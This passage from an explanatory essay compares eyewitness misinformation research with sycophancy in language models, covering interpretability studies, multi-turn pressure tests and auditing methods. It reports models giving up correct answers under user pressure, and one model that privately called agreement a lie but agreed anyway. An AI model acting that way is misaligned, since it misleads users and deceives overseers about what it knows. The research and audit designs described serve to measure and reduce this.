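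McCloskey and Zaragoza avoided this problem with the modified test, in which people choose between the hammer and a new item, such as a screwdriver. People who would have chosen the wrench now have to guess like everyone else who has forgotten, so the misled group's score returns to 70%. If the account had destroyed some memories, the misled group would still do worse, as shown in the last row of the table, which assumes that the account erased a quarter of them.

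| Group | Remember the hammer | Hammer or wrench? | Hammer or screwdriver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, no memory lost | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, a quarter of memories lost | 30% | 47.5% | 65% |

In McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiments, misled people did about as well on the modified test as the control group. This was strong evidence against the overwriting explanation, but it did not rule it out. In the table, losing a quarter of the memories lowers the modified score by only five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, an experimenter would need nearly 1,400 people in each group if each answered one question. The modified test also presents the hammer, a strong reminder, so it may miss a memory that is merely blocked. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) reports that a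 later analysis of many modified-test experiments found a small but reliable effect.

Belli (1989) replied with a different test, in which people answer yes or no about a single tool. If the false account only influences people who have forgotten, those who adopt the wrench will wrongly say "no" to the hammer and correctly say "no" to the screwdriver. With the numbers above, accuracy falls from 70 to 55% on the hammer and rises from 70 to 85% on the screwdriver. Belli found that accuracy fell more on the original item than it rose on the new one, which suggests that the false account had impaired some memories. But people who remember the hammer and defer to the written account would produce the same pattern, because they say "no" to the hammer against their own memory and would have said "no" to the screwdriver anyway.

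The review of 480 studies provides further evidence against pure guessing. In McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument, the effect comes entirely from people who have forgotten the original detail, so it should shrink as memory improves. If 80% remembered the hammer, the control group would score 90% and the misled group 85%, a gap of five points instead of 15. But across the 480 studies, the effect was larger where control groups were more accurate. The studies differ in many other ways, and a control group already near chance has little accuracy to lose, but this is not the pattern expected from guessing alone.

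Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated part of the 1978 work online, using a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from a supposed fellow witness. Misled participants again named the right sign less often. The experimenters then offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points on their confidence, so going along with the other witness could lose them points. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so compliance or strategy probably explains only part of it.

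In Wiechert and colleagues' last experiment, people received the false account before the video, and it had no effect. If people report a suggestion only because it is more active in memory, they might be expected to report it in either order. The researchers see the result as support for overwriting or blocking, since a suggestion can't replace a memory that hasn't formed yet. They warn that the order itself may be responsible, because reading about a traffic sign, for instance, could make people look out for one.

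### Remembering a detail but not where it came from

A witness may remember the hammer from the slides and the wrench from the account and still say that the burglar had a wrench. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) thought that many errors in these experiments were failures of source monitoring. They asked some people whether each item had been in the picture, and others whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misinformation effect appeared with the yes-or-no question but not with the question about sources. People apparently knew where the suggested items came from but did not use that knowledge until they were asked about sources.

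Blank and Launay cite several experiments in which people often claimed to have seen the suggested detail in the original event, even when the test asked them for its source. Lindsay (1990) used a stricter instruction, telling participants that the story they had read did not contain the right answer to any question on the test. Participants who remembered reading about the wrench therefore had good reason not to report it, so those who reported it anyway most likely believed they had seen it.

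The modified test cannot detect this kind of error, because a belief about an event can change without any loss of the original memory. Someone who sincerely believes they saw a wrench may still recognise the hammer when the only alternative is a screwdriver. They would score as well as the control group, and McCloskey and Zaragoza would be right that the memory of the hammer had not been erased. But if a police officer asked what tool the burglar carried, that person would honestly say "a wrench".

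An exceptional memory does not seem to protect people either. In their 2025 history of the effect, Loftus and colleagues describe a study in which people who can recall their own past in extraordinary detail were as likely as anyone else to accept misinformation.

### Warnings

If the original memory often survives, telling witnesses that they may have received false information should help them. Blank and Launay combined the results of 25 papers on warnings given after the misinformation and immediately before the test. At that point, a warning can affect only how people search their memory and what they decide to report.

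They measured the misinformation effect as an odds ratio, the control group's odds of being correct divided by the misled group's. If the control group is 80% correct, its odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If the misled group is 60% correct, its odds are 1.5, so the ratio is 2.67. A ratio of 1 means no effect. In experiments that compared people with and without a warning, the ratio for memory of the original details was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. If the control group were 70% correct, the misled group would be about 41% correct without a warning and 61% correct with one.

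Blank and Launay describe this as a reduction to 43% of the original size, which is 1.47 divided by 3.40. This figure understates how well the warnings worked, because even a perfect warning would leave a ratio of 1. On the logarithmic scale they used for their calculations, where no effect is 0, about 31% of the effect remained. Endorsement of the false detail itself fell less, and about 47% remained on that scale.

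Specific warnings, such as those naming the false detail, were not reliably more effective than general warnings that the account could contain errors. Attacking the source's credibility did not reliably help either. The best results came from three studies in which participants learned why the experimenter had given them false information. Warnings barely reduced accuracy in control groups, so they did not simply make people doubt everything.

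A warning cannot restore an erased memory, so at least part of the usual effect must have a cause other than erasure. But the improvement does not prove that people recovered their memory of the hammer. In the example, if a warning persuaded everyone to ignore the account, the people who had adopted the wrench would go back to guessing, and the score would rise from 55 to 70% without anyone recovering a memory.

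### Recalling the event before the misinformation

*Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, 2009) reports that people who recalled an event before receiving misleading information were more susceptible to it. The researchers had expected early recall to protect against suggestion, and it does seem obvious that witnesses should give their own account before anyone can mislead them. The cross-examination experiments in the previous section fit that expectation, since participants had answered simple questions before the leading ones and mostly resisted the suggestions.

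In one experiment, 36 students watched about 40 minutes of the television series *24*. Half then answered questions on 24 details, such as what a terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant (a syringe), while the rest played Tetris. Later everyone heard a summary of the episode with some details changed, such as a rag soaked in chloroform instead of the syringe. On the final test, students who had answered the early questions reported the false details about 20 percentage points more often than the Tetris players. An experiment with 60 older adults gave almost the same increase.

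Chan and colleagues then asked 48 other students to write down everything they remembered for each question, whether or not they thought it was right. Those who had taken the early test still reported 21 percentage points more of the false details. But they recalled the correct details about as often as the others did (54% compared with 52%). The early test had apparently helped them learn the false account, perhaps by drawing their attention to the details that the account changed. Chan and colleagues also thought that recalling a memory might make it temporarily easier to disrupt, and that the ordinary benefit of practice could have hidden the damage.

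How often this happens is uncertain. A University of California dissertation, *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility*, notes that many attempts to find the effect have given mixed or null results, and the review of 480 studies found that early testing had no significant effect in either direction. The results may depend partly on how memory is tested at the end. In *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested*, early recall helped people identify the source of items that had appeared in only one place, but increased confusion when the test included items that had appeared in more than one. Early questioning is therefore not a dependable defence, at least when it consists of specific questions about details that someone later misreports.

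### Two places where a falsehood can be

One part of the dispute, whether misleading information overwrites the original memory, is easy to settle for a language model. A false statement in a conversation cannot overwrite anything in the model's weights, so the model should answer as it did before when asked again in a fresh context. Psychologists cannot question a witness again as if the suggestion had never been made, so they needed a memory test that replaced the suggested item with a new one.

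Training does change the weights. If many training documents repeat the same falsehood, the model may produce it in every new conversation. This is closer to overwriting, although the weights may still hold the true version. If a company trains its next model on users' conversations, a falsehood from someone's context can also end up in that model's weights.

An auditor should therefore use different tests for contamination from the context and contamination from training. To find the influence of a statement in the context, the auditor can delete it and ask the question again. To find the influence of training, the auditor needs either a copy of the model from before that training or ground truth from outside the model. Deleting the statement is probably better than warning the model about it, since Dubois and colleagues reduced sycophancy more by withholding the user's statement than by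 telling the model not to be sycophantic.

A model that accepts a false statement in its context may be acting reasonably. Its training data stops at some date, and a user who says that a company has a new chief executive may well be right. No sensible reader should accept Kümpel and Warstadt's counterfactual statement that the capital of France is London, but most statements that conflict with a model's training are less absurd. To measure suggestibility rather than reasonable trust in newer information, experimenters need statements that are clearly false.

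### What happens inside the network

Although a model's weights do not change during a conversation, we can still ask whether misleading information changes its belief or only its answer. A user's opinion might change which answer the model's computation favours from early on, or the model might arrive at the right answer and then give the user's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference inside the network in *When Truth Is Overridden*.

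The study first measured the behaviour of seven open models. Most had around 7 billion parameters and all were released by 2024, so they are considerably weaker than current models. They answered multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, with or without a remark from the user such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong. On average, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

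McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument applies to this figure almost unchanged. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Without seeing the user's opinion, it would score 55%. If it adopted the user's answer on every question it would otherwise guess, it would agree with the user on 60% of the questions while still answering the other 40% correctly. The average agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that opinions override knowledge. Better evidence comes from questions that the model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion. Seo and colleagues tracked such cases and found that the models they tested did abandon correct answers, with smaller models doing so more often.

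Wang and colleagues then examined two of the models in detail. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers that the previous one produced. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can convert the numbers at any layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. The prediction comes as a raw score, or logit, for every possible token. For each of the four options, Wang and colleagues calculated

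DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest of the four logits) / (highest of the four − lowest of the four)

so that the favourite at each layer scores 1 and the least favoured option scores 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Results with and without a user opinion diverged between about layers 16 and 19. The correct answer's score rose when the user gave no opinion. When the user gave one, their answer became the leading one at around layer 19, and the model never strongly favoured the correct answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion prevents the model's knowledge from producing a preference. In humans, this would be closer to blocked retrieval than to compliance.

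Under this formula, a low score can mean either that the knowledge never emerged or that it emerged but another answer had a higher logit. Suppose that at some layer, when the user gives no opinion, the correct answer has a logit of 6 and the three wrong answers have 2 each. The correct answer scores 1. If the user's opinion raises one wrong answer's logit to 12 and changes nothing else, the correct answer's score drops to (6 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.4. Its own logit is still 6, which is higher than the logits of the two wrong answers the user did not mention.

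Comparing the correct answer with only the two wrong answers the user didn't mention separates these readings. This is the modified test carried out inside the network. An evaluator without access to the network can run the ordinary version, in which the user says that the answer is a wrench, and the list of options contains the hammer and several new tools but no wrench. If the model is as accurate as it is when the user gives no opinion, its knowledge was still available. The user should name the answer instead of its letter, since the letter would now refer to a different option.

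Wang and colleagues also compared the model's full predictions, over all tokens, with and without the opinion. The predictions hardly differed until about the last third of the network, and the difference in Llama peaked around layer 23, a few layers after the model had begun to favor the user's answer. They interpret this as two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's internal representation. But it may be a single shift measured in two ways. The decision score covers only the four answer letters, and a change among those letters would barely change the full prediction until the model gave them most of the probability.

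Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence is causal and comes from activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy the internal numbers at a chosen layer from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Patching the critical layers reduced sycophancy, so those layers help carry the opinion's influence to the answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had earlier studied conflicts between a memorised fact, such as a country's capital, and a contradictory statement in the context. They traced the outcome to particular attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of the text to another. Wang and colleagues note that this finding does not extend well to other kinds of knowledge.

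None of this establishes that a model represented the right answer as true while giving another, as a lying witness would. This is also hard to establish when trying to detect lies from a model's internal activity.

### Whether a model can tell who said what

Source monitoring should be easier for a model than for a person, because the log of the model's actions, the user's accusation and the model's earlier replies may all still be in the context, with markers showing where each turn begins. In principle, a model could always identify where a claim came from just by attending to those markers.

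Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's answer depends on whose opinion it is given, but little on how expert the user claims to be. All seven models followed a wrong opinion more when it belonged to the user ("I believe") than when it belonged to someone else ("They believe"), and the first-person version caused larger changes in the later layers. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, and the models' internal representations of these users largely overlapped. Seo and colleagues found similarly small effects of claimed expertise in a larger set of models.

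People can be much more selective about which sources they trust. Blank and Launay describe a 1980 experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which the misinformation effect almost disappeared when the false account came from the lawyer for the driver in the accident. A model that gives a beginner's guess as much weight as an expert's judgment may lack this defence against unreliable sources. Still, following a source and misidentifying it are different errors. A model might defer to a user's accusation but still correctly report, if asked, that only the user had made it.

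An auditor can test this by adapting Lindsay and Johnson's question. Suppose the user has said that the model edited the test files, but the log shows that it never touched them. After the model responds, the auditor asks whether the claim about the edit appears in the log, in the user's messages, in both or in neither, and checks the answer against the transcript. If the model says it made the edit but attributes the claim to the user alone, it has changed its answer but still identifies the source correctly. If it says that the edit is in the log, it has made the same mistake as a witness who remembers seeing the wrench.

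The test works only while the original text is still in the model's context. When software summarizes a long conversation, "the user says the model edited the test files" can become "the model edited the test files". The accusation then looks like a recorded fact, and even a model that reads its context perfectly cannot tell that it came from the user. An auditor who suspects this should compare the summary with the full log before questioning the model.

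## Repeated questions, negative feedback and confidence

An interviewer can distort a witness's answer without supplying any false detail, by repeating the question or saying that the first answer was wrong. Both suggest that the interviewer wants a different answer, though they give the witness no new information about the event. A user who replies to a model with "Are you sure?" makes much the same suggestion.

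### Yield and Shift

In the 1980s the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed a test that scores people's responses to misleading questions and to criticism separately. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, describe how it works:

1. The examiner reads out a short story about a woman who loses her handbag to an attacker on holiday in Spain.
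2. The person recalls as much of the story as they can, and in the full procedure does so again about 50 minutes later.
3. The examiner asks 20 questions. Five are neutral. Ten invite the person to agree with something that is not in the story, and five offer two alternatives that are both wrong.
4. However well the person did, the examiner says that they have "made a number of errors" and must try to be more accurate.
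5. The examiner asks the same 20 questions again.

For each round, the examiner scores Yield, the number of the 15 misleading questions that the person accepts. Shift is the number of answers, out of all 20, that the person changes in either direction after the criticism. A second version of the scale uses a story about a boy's bicycle accident. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* quotes one of that version's misleading questions, "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?"

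Hein and colleagues gave a written version to 560 German students online. The students accepted an average of 1.44 misleading questions in the first round and 1.99 in the second, and changed an average of 1.81 answers between rounds. Acceptance rose by only 0.55, about a third of the number of changes. Some students changed answers to neutral questions, and others stopped accepting a suggestion they had accepted before. The results for each question show that new acceptances can explain at most about one of the 1.8 changes. A high Shift score shows that someone is easy to unsettle, but not that criticism pushed them toward the suggested answers.

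The students were also much less suggestible than people in other studies, and a single question accounted for a third of first-round Yield. Because they accepted so few suggestions, the written test gives little information about any one person.

### Asking children the same question twice

Repetition can change answers even without criticism. In *The Effects of Repeated Questioning on Young Children's Eyewitness Testimony* (1996), Memon and Vartoukian had two actors interrupt a class of five-year-olds and a class of seven-year-olds with a flute performance and an argument. About five minutes later, an interviewer asked each of the 44 children 30 questions, including ten repeats.

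When the interviewer in Memon and Vartoukian's experiment repeated an open question, the children gave more correct details. Averaged over the groups, the accuracy of open answers rose from about 57% to 63%, while that of closed answers fell from about 66% to 60%. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant, so the experiment is weaker evidence against repeating closed questions than their conclusion suggests. Warning the children that some questions might be repeated did not help, and the older children's open answers were less accurate with the warning.

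Larger experiments found clearer effects. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), 136 children answered 20 questions three times each, a week after watching a presentation. They kept the same answer to only three-quarters of the questions. When children changed an answer, they typically did so the second time they were asked and then kept the new one. Changes were most common for questions the children had no way of answering, and accuracy on those fell with repetition. Krahenbuhl, Blades and Eiser (2009), in *Effect of Repeated Questioning on Children's Accuracy and Consistency in Eyewitness Testimony*, asked each question five times in different words and also found that accuracy fell at the first repetition, but not after that. A child who gives the same answer four times in a row may therefore still be wrong.

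Children in real cases seem to change their answers less than children in experiments. In *The effects of question repetition on responses*, Andrews, Lamb and Lyon examined 12,169 repeated questions to 120 children and found that the children seldom contradicted themselves. Two earlier studies of forensic interviews found contradiction rates of 7% and 10.8%. Abuse is more memorable than a classroom performance, which may explain the difference. But researchers who work from transcripts usually cannot tell whether a contradiction is a mistake or a correction.

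Changing an answer can be a reasonable response to a repeated question. *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions* (2020) models this as an inference about why the question came up again. Suppose a child is 80% sure of an answer, and a teacher who knows the truth asks again after 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. Once the teacher asks again, the probability that the child was right is

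(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%

and the child should reconsider. If the questioner doesn't know the truth, the repetition carries no information and the child should remain 80% sure. A police officer usually doesn't know what happened, but a child who is used to teachers may assume otherwise. A model that reads "Are you sure?" usually can't tell whether the user knows the answer either.

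### A version for models

An auditor can build the same test around the record of a task. The model gets the record and answers a set of questions, most of which presuppose something false, such as "Did you delete the test file before or after you ran the program?" when it deleted nothing. The auditor then tells the model it made several errors and repeats the questions. On the human scale, the examiner criticises everyone, so the results can't separate the effect of criticism from that of repetition. With a model, the auditor can also replay the same first answers and repeat the questions without the criticism.

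Shift needs more careful interpretation because it counts every changed answer, whether the change was giving in to pressure or correcting a mistake. Here is an invented example with two models and 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the criticism | 80 | 80 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 16 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4 | 16 |
| Shift | 20 | 20 |
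| Right answers after the criticism | 68 | 92 |

Both models have a Shift of 20, but after the criticism Model A had twelve fewer right answers and Model B had twelve more. The auditor should also calculate what percentage of its initially right answers and of its initially wrong answers each model changed. Model A changed 16 of its 80 right answers and 4 of its 20 wrong ones, or 20% of each, so it was no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Model B changed 5% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

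Some changes would have happened without any criticism. If Model A changes six right answers to wrong ones when the auditor only repeats the questions, the criticism accounts for about ten of the 16 changes.

Researchers often call a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on the regressive rate because a change to the right answer is not clearly an error. Such a change doesn't necessarily show good judgment either, since a model that always adopts the user's answer will be right whenever the user is.

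### "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven tasks in a 2023 experiment, the models changed 46% of their answers. Those models are now several generations old, and the figure does not separate corrections from mistakes.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, report changes from right to wrong answers separately from changes from wrong to right. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They asked trivia questions and then expressed doubt, claimed expertise, said the answer was upsetting, or said that everyone else disagreed. Qwen and Llama replaced a right answer with a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, respectively, but replaced a wrong answer with the right one only 13% and 14% of the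 time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because there are many wrong answers to move to and only one right one, but the net effect was harmful. Qwen answered about 47% of the original pool of questions correctly. At these rates, challenging every answer would leave it right about a third of the time. Challenges would help it on average only if it had initially answered fewer than about 23% of the questions correctly.

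Llama also withdrew 8% of its right answers without offering another, compared with 1% for Qwen. An auditor should count these withdrawals separately from false answers, since a model that says "I'm no longer sure" has not given a false answer. Plain doubt changed more of Qwen's answers than an emotional appeal did, while the emotional appeal changed more of Llama's.

Small differences in the challenge matter too. Gupta and colleagues found that "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?" made models give the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often than a challenge that named no answer. Moving an instruction about answer format from the challenge to the original question made one small model give in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often.

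*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed study of recent commercial models. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models, mostly with visible reasoning switched off. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer, a line from the user and a request to answer again. In the control version, they deleted only the user's line. The difference in results between the two versions is the effect of that line, without the changes that happen by chance.

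On moral questions, the models that changed their verdicts most often when the user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that did so most often when the user only disputed the answer, and the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. A single score for "resistance to pushback" could not show both results.

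Moral questions have no agreed answers to score against, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in. Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of control replies but in 70 to 91% of replies to most of the challenges, and between 85 and 94% of those recalculations ended on the correct side. When Haiku 4.5 showed no working after a fairly confident opinion, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6 is close to Model B in the invented example, and Haiku 4.5 is worse than Model A.

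### Pressure over many turns

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is sure of something false and raises a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 conversations began with a question that contained a false factual assumption, and another 100 began with a request for advice based on a stereotype. A run ended when the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of runs that had ended this way. The factual columns also count runs in which the model failed to give the correct position at the start.

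| Model | Not correct at the start | Factual, by turn 5 | Factual, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |

A test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of these failures. Each run ends at the first collapse, so the model can't recover and the totals can only rise. The rising totals therefore don't show that pressure becomes more effective as it continues. In the factual conversations, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 27% of the runs still going between turns 6 and 10, but in 11% of those still going between turns 16 and 20, probably because it had already abandoned the claims it held least firmly.

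The content of the pressure mattered as well as its length. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive simulated user with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Across the models, 44% of emotional appeals and 20% of appeals to logic were followed by a reply weaker than the previous one. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.

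Tang and colleagues checked whether the correct position was still present in a model's reasoning at the moment of collapse, for models whose reasoning they could read. In the factual conversations, it was present in 83% of the collapses they could check for DeepSeek and Gemini, and in half of those for Claude. In one run, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the note did not appear in its reply. This looks more like compliance than a changed belief. Wang and colleagues' measurements inside a small model had instead suggested that an opinion stops the right answer from becoming the model's top answer. Both may happen, in different models or at different stages of a conversation.

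### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Models can be trained to hold their ground, but they still need to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues measured these two behaviours separately in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer.

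Before extra training, Llama 3.1 gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Ma and colleagues trained it to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave up right answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it used the notes to correct itself also fell, by 54 points.

The trade-off was common, but on questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 better at both resisting pressure and accepting correction. In three of the four models, training against pressure worked on all four datasets but reduced some measure of correction on three of them, sometimes by only a point or two. The fourth model, Qwen3, already resisted pressure well, and the training made it give way more often. Training on both goals together reduced the trade-off without removing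 it. Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of the network behind giving way to pressure and accepting correction overlapped substantially, which may be why weakening one can weaken the other.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, had more success with a training method that rewards resistance to pressure and attention to evidence separately, and their models improved on both. However, a separate program scored the models by judging whether two replies contradicted each other, so the results are hard to compare with rates of right and wrong answers. The trade-off probably depends on the training method, and a developer who reports less sycophancy should also report how often the model accepts a justified correction.

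### Confidence before and after feedback

Feedback can change how sure witnesses are even when their answers stay the same. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, Wells and Bradfield (1998) showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to pick him out of a set of photographs. The gunman was not among the photographs, so all 352 people who made an identification were wrong. The experimenter then told some of them that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing.

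The people who received confirmation remembered having been more certain when they made the choice. They also remembered having had a better view of the gunman, although the feedback could not have changed what they saw. The effect was smaller, but still present, in people who had rated their certainty before the feedback. The effect was just as strong in those who denied that the feedback had influenced them. A witness who sounds certain in court may therefore have become certain after the identification, because of something a police officer said.

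Wixted and Wells (2017) argue in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that, contrary to what psychologists used to think, a witness's confidence at the first identification is a good guide to accuracy if the police run the lineup properly. The lineup should contain only one suspect, who does not stand out. The officer running it should not know who the suspect is and should warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness should state their confidence immediately. Under these conditions, high-confidence identifications of the suspect were right roughly 95% of the time or more in the experiments Wixted and Wells reviewed, and low-confidence identifications were much less reliable.

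The 95% figure depends on how often the suspect is guilty. Suppose it comes from experiments in which half the lineups contain the culprit, so the odds that an identification is correct are 19 to 1. If the police put the culprit in only one lineup in five, the odds fall to 19 to 4, and identifications made with the same confidence are 83% accurate. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Convicting with Confidence?*, warn against relying too heavily on confidence when real identifications so often fall short of ideal conditions. A relationship that holds across many witnesses may also be a poor guide to one who is unusually bad at recognising faces. But these objections do not support using confidence expressed at trial instead, because feedback has had more time to influence it.

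### How sure a model is

Models also become confident in answers they have just adopted. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which pressure turned a right answer into a wrong one. Before the pressure, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 90% and the suggested wrong answer 6%. The pressure raised the wrong answer's probability by 79 percentage points. An auditor who measured confidence only after the pressure would see a high probability for the wrong answer and no trace of the earlier probabilities.

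A model's confidence before any challenge only weakly predicts whether its answer will change. In the same study, given one answer that changed and one that didn't, the model's initial probability would typically identify the one that changed 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that more hedged answers were more likely to change later. Huang and Zhang measured uncertainty by asking the same moral question 21 times. A user's opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers varied than on those it always answered the same way. But the model gave consistent answers to so many questions that these still accounted for about half the total effect in the models that moved most.

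The confidence that a model states is often too high, and some of the excess comes from the question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, whose example of the same man's two birth years appeared earlier, use this to correct it. The model first generates rival answers and then rates its confidence in each of them separately. In the simplest case,

corrected confidence = stated confidence / total stated confidence in all the rival answers

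with the total counted as 100% if it is lower. Suppose a model gives 60% for 1980, 60% for 1990 and 30% for 1985. The total is 150%, so the corrected figures are 40%, 40% and 20%. The full method gives less weight to answers that overlap, and then averages the result with how often the model produces the answer by itself.

On two sets of factual questions, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about 8 and 9 percentage points compared with the best alternative. It works only if the question inflates confidence in all the rival answers by about the same factor, which is plausible for birth years but less so when one of them is a popular misconception. The model must also rate each answer without access to its other ratings. A witness who has just said they are 60% sure of one year will remember that when the interviewer suggests another.

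### Starting the interview again

By the second interview, a witness has already answered questions, heard the interviewer's reaction and perhaps settled on a version of events, and the interviewer can't undo this. An auditor can question a language model in separate fresh contexts, with and without criticism, and compare its answers.

Repeating a question in one conversation provides less evidence than asking it in separate, fresh contexts. Huang and Zhang found that, without any pressure, a model answering moral questions repeated the answer already in the conversation more often than it gave that answer from scratch, even if it rarely gave that answer. An auditor who gets "no" three times in one conversation therefore has something close to one answer, rather than the three that fresh contexts would provide.

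The number of runs determines how small an effect the auditor can detect. Gupta and colleagues use 20 runs for each question, because a model that gives in one time in five will usually not do so in a single test. The chance that it never gives in across 20 runs is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Measuring the rate precisely requires more runs. If a model says "no" in 14 of 20 runs, the 95% margin of error around 70% is about 20 percentage points, and 200 runs would reduce it to about 6.

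Disagreement between runs is useful information. In humans, the evidence on whether consistency indicates accuracy is mixed. *That's not what you said the first time* had people recall a list several times and found that items they reported inconsistently were less accurate, whether they dropped the items or first reported them later. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* cites eyewitness research that found only a weak relation between consistency and accuracy. With a model, the auditor can at least rule out earlier questioning as the cause of the disagreement.

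Agreement between runs is weaker evidence because a falsehood in the weights or a misleading phrase in the question affects every run, and repetition only averages out chance. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that their method, using ten calls to the model, gave better confidence estimates than measuring how often 100 sampled answers agreed. If 200 fresh contexts all produce a denial that the model edited the test files, the auditor can estimate precisely how often it gives that answer, but still has to check the log to find out whether the answer is true.

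## Open questions, forced choices and the cognitive interview

Questions differ in the answers they permit as well as in what they suggest. "What colour was the car?" lets witnesses answer in their own words or say that they didn't notice. "Was the car green or blue?" offers two answers, and a witness who is sure of neither has to guess or object to the question. Interviewers are usually taught to start with open questions because witnesses answer them more accurately. This is good advice, but much of the accuracy comes from something other than openness.

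### The freedom to leave things out

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) score a witness's account in two ways. Quantity is the share of what happened that the witness reports correctly, and accuracy is the share of what the witness reports that is correct. If five people were in a room and the witness correctly names three, quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% and quantity stays the same. The two scores are always equal under forced report, where the witness must answer every question, and can differ only under free report, where the witness may decline.

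This distinction resolved a disagreement between two groups of psychologists. Eyewitness researchers trusted free recall more than multiple-choice questions, while researchers who tested memory for word lists kept finding that people did better when they could choose from options. The usual comparison changes both the question format and the freedom to skip, because people recalling freely can leave things out and people taking a multiple-choice test normally cannot. In three experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith added the two missing combinations, a recall test with no skipping and a multiple-choice test with skipping. When both groups could skip, multiple choice was as accurate as recall, so the advantage of open recall had come entirely from the freedom to withhold an answer.

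Koriat and Goldsmith explain how a person decides whether to withhold an answer in three steps. The person finds the best answer they can, estimates the probability that it is right, and reports it only if that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose answers are spread evenly over eleven levels of confidence, from 0 to 100%, and whose confidence at each level exactly matches the percentage of answers that are right. The table shows the results for four thresholds.

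| Answers only if at least this sure | Questions answered | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (forced report) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 41% |
| 80% | 27% | 90% | 25% |
| 100% | 9% | 100% | 9% |

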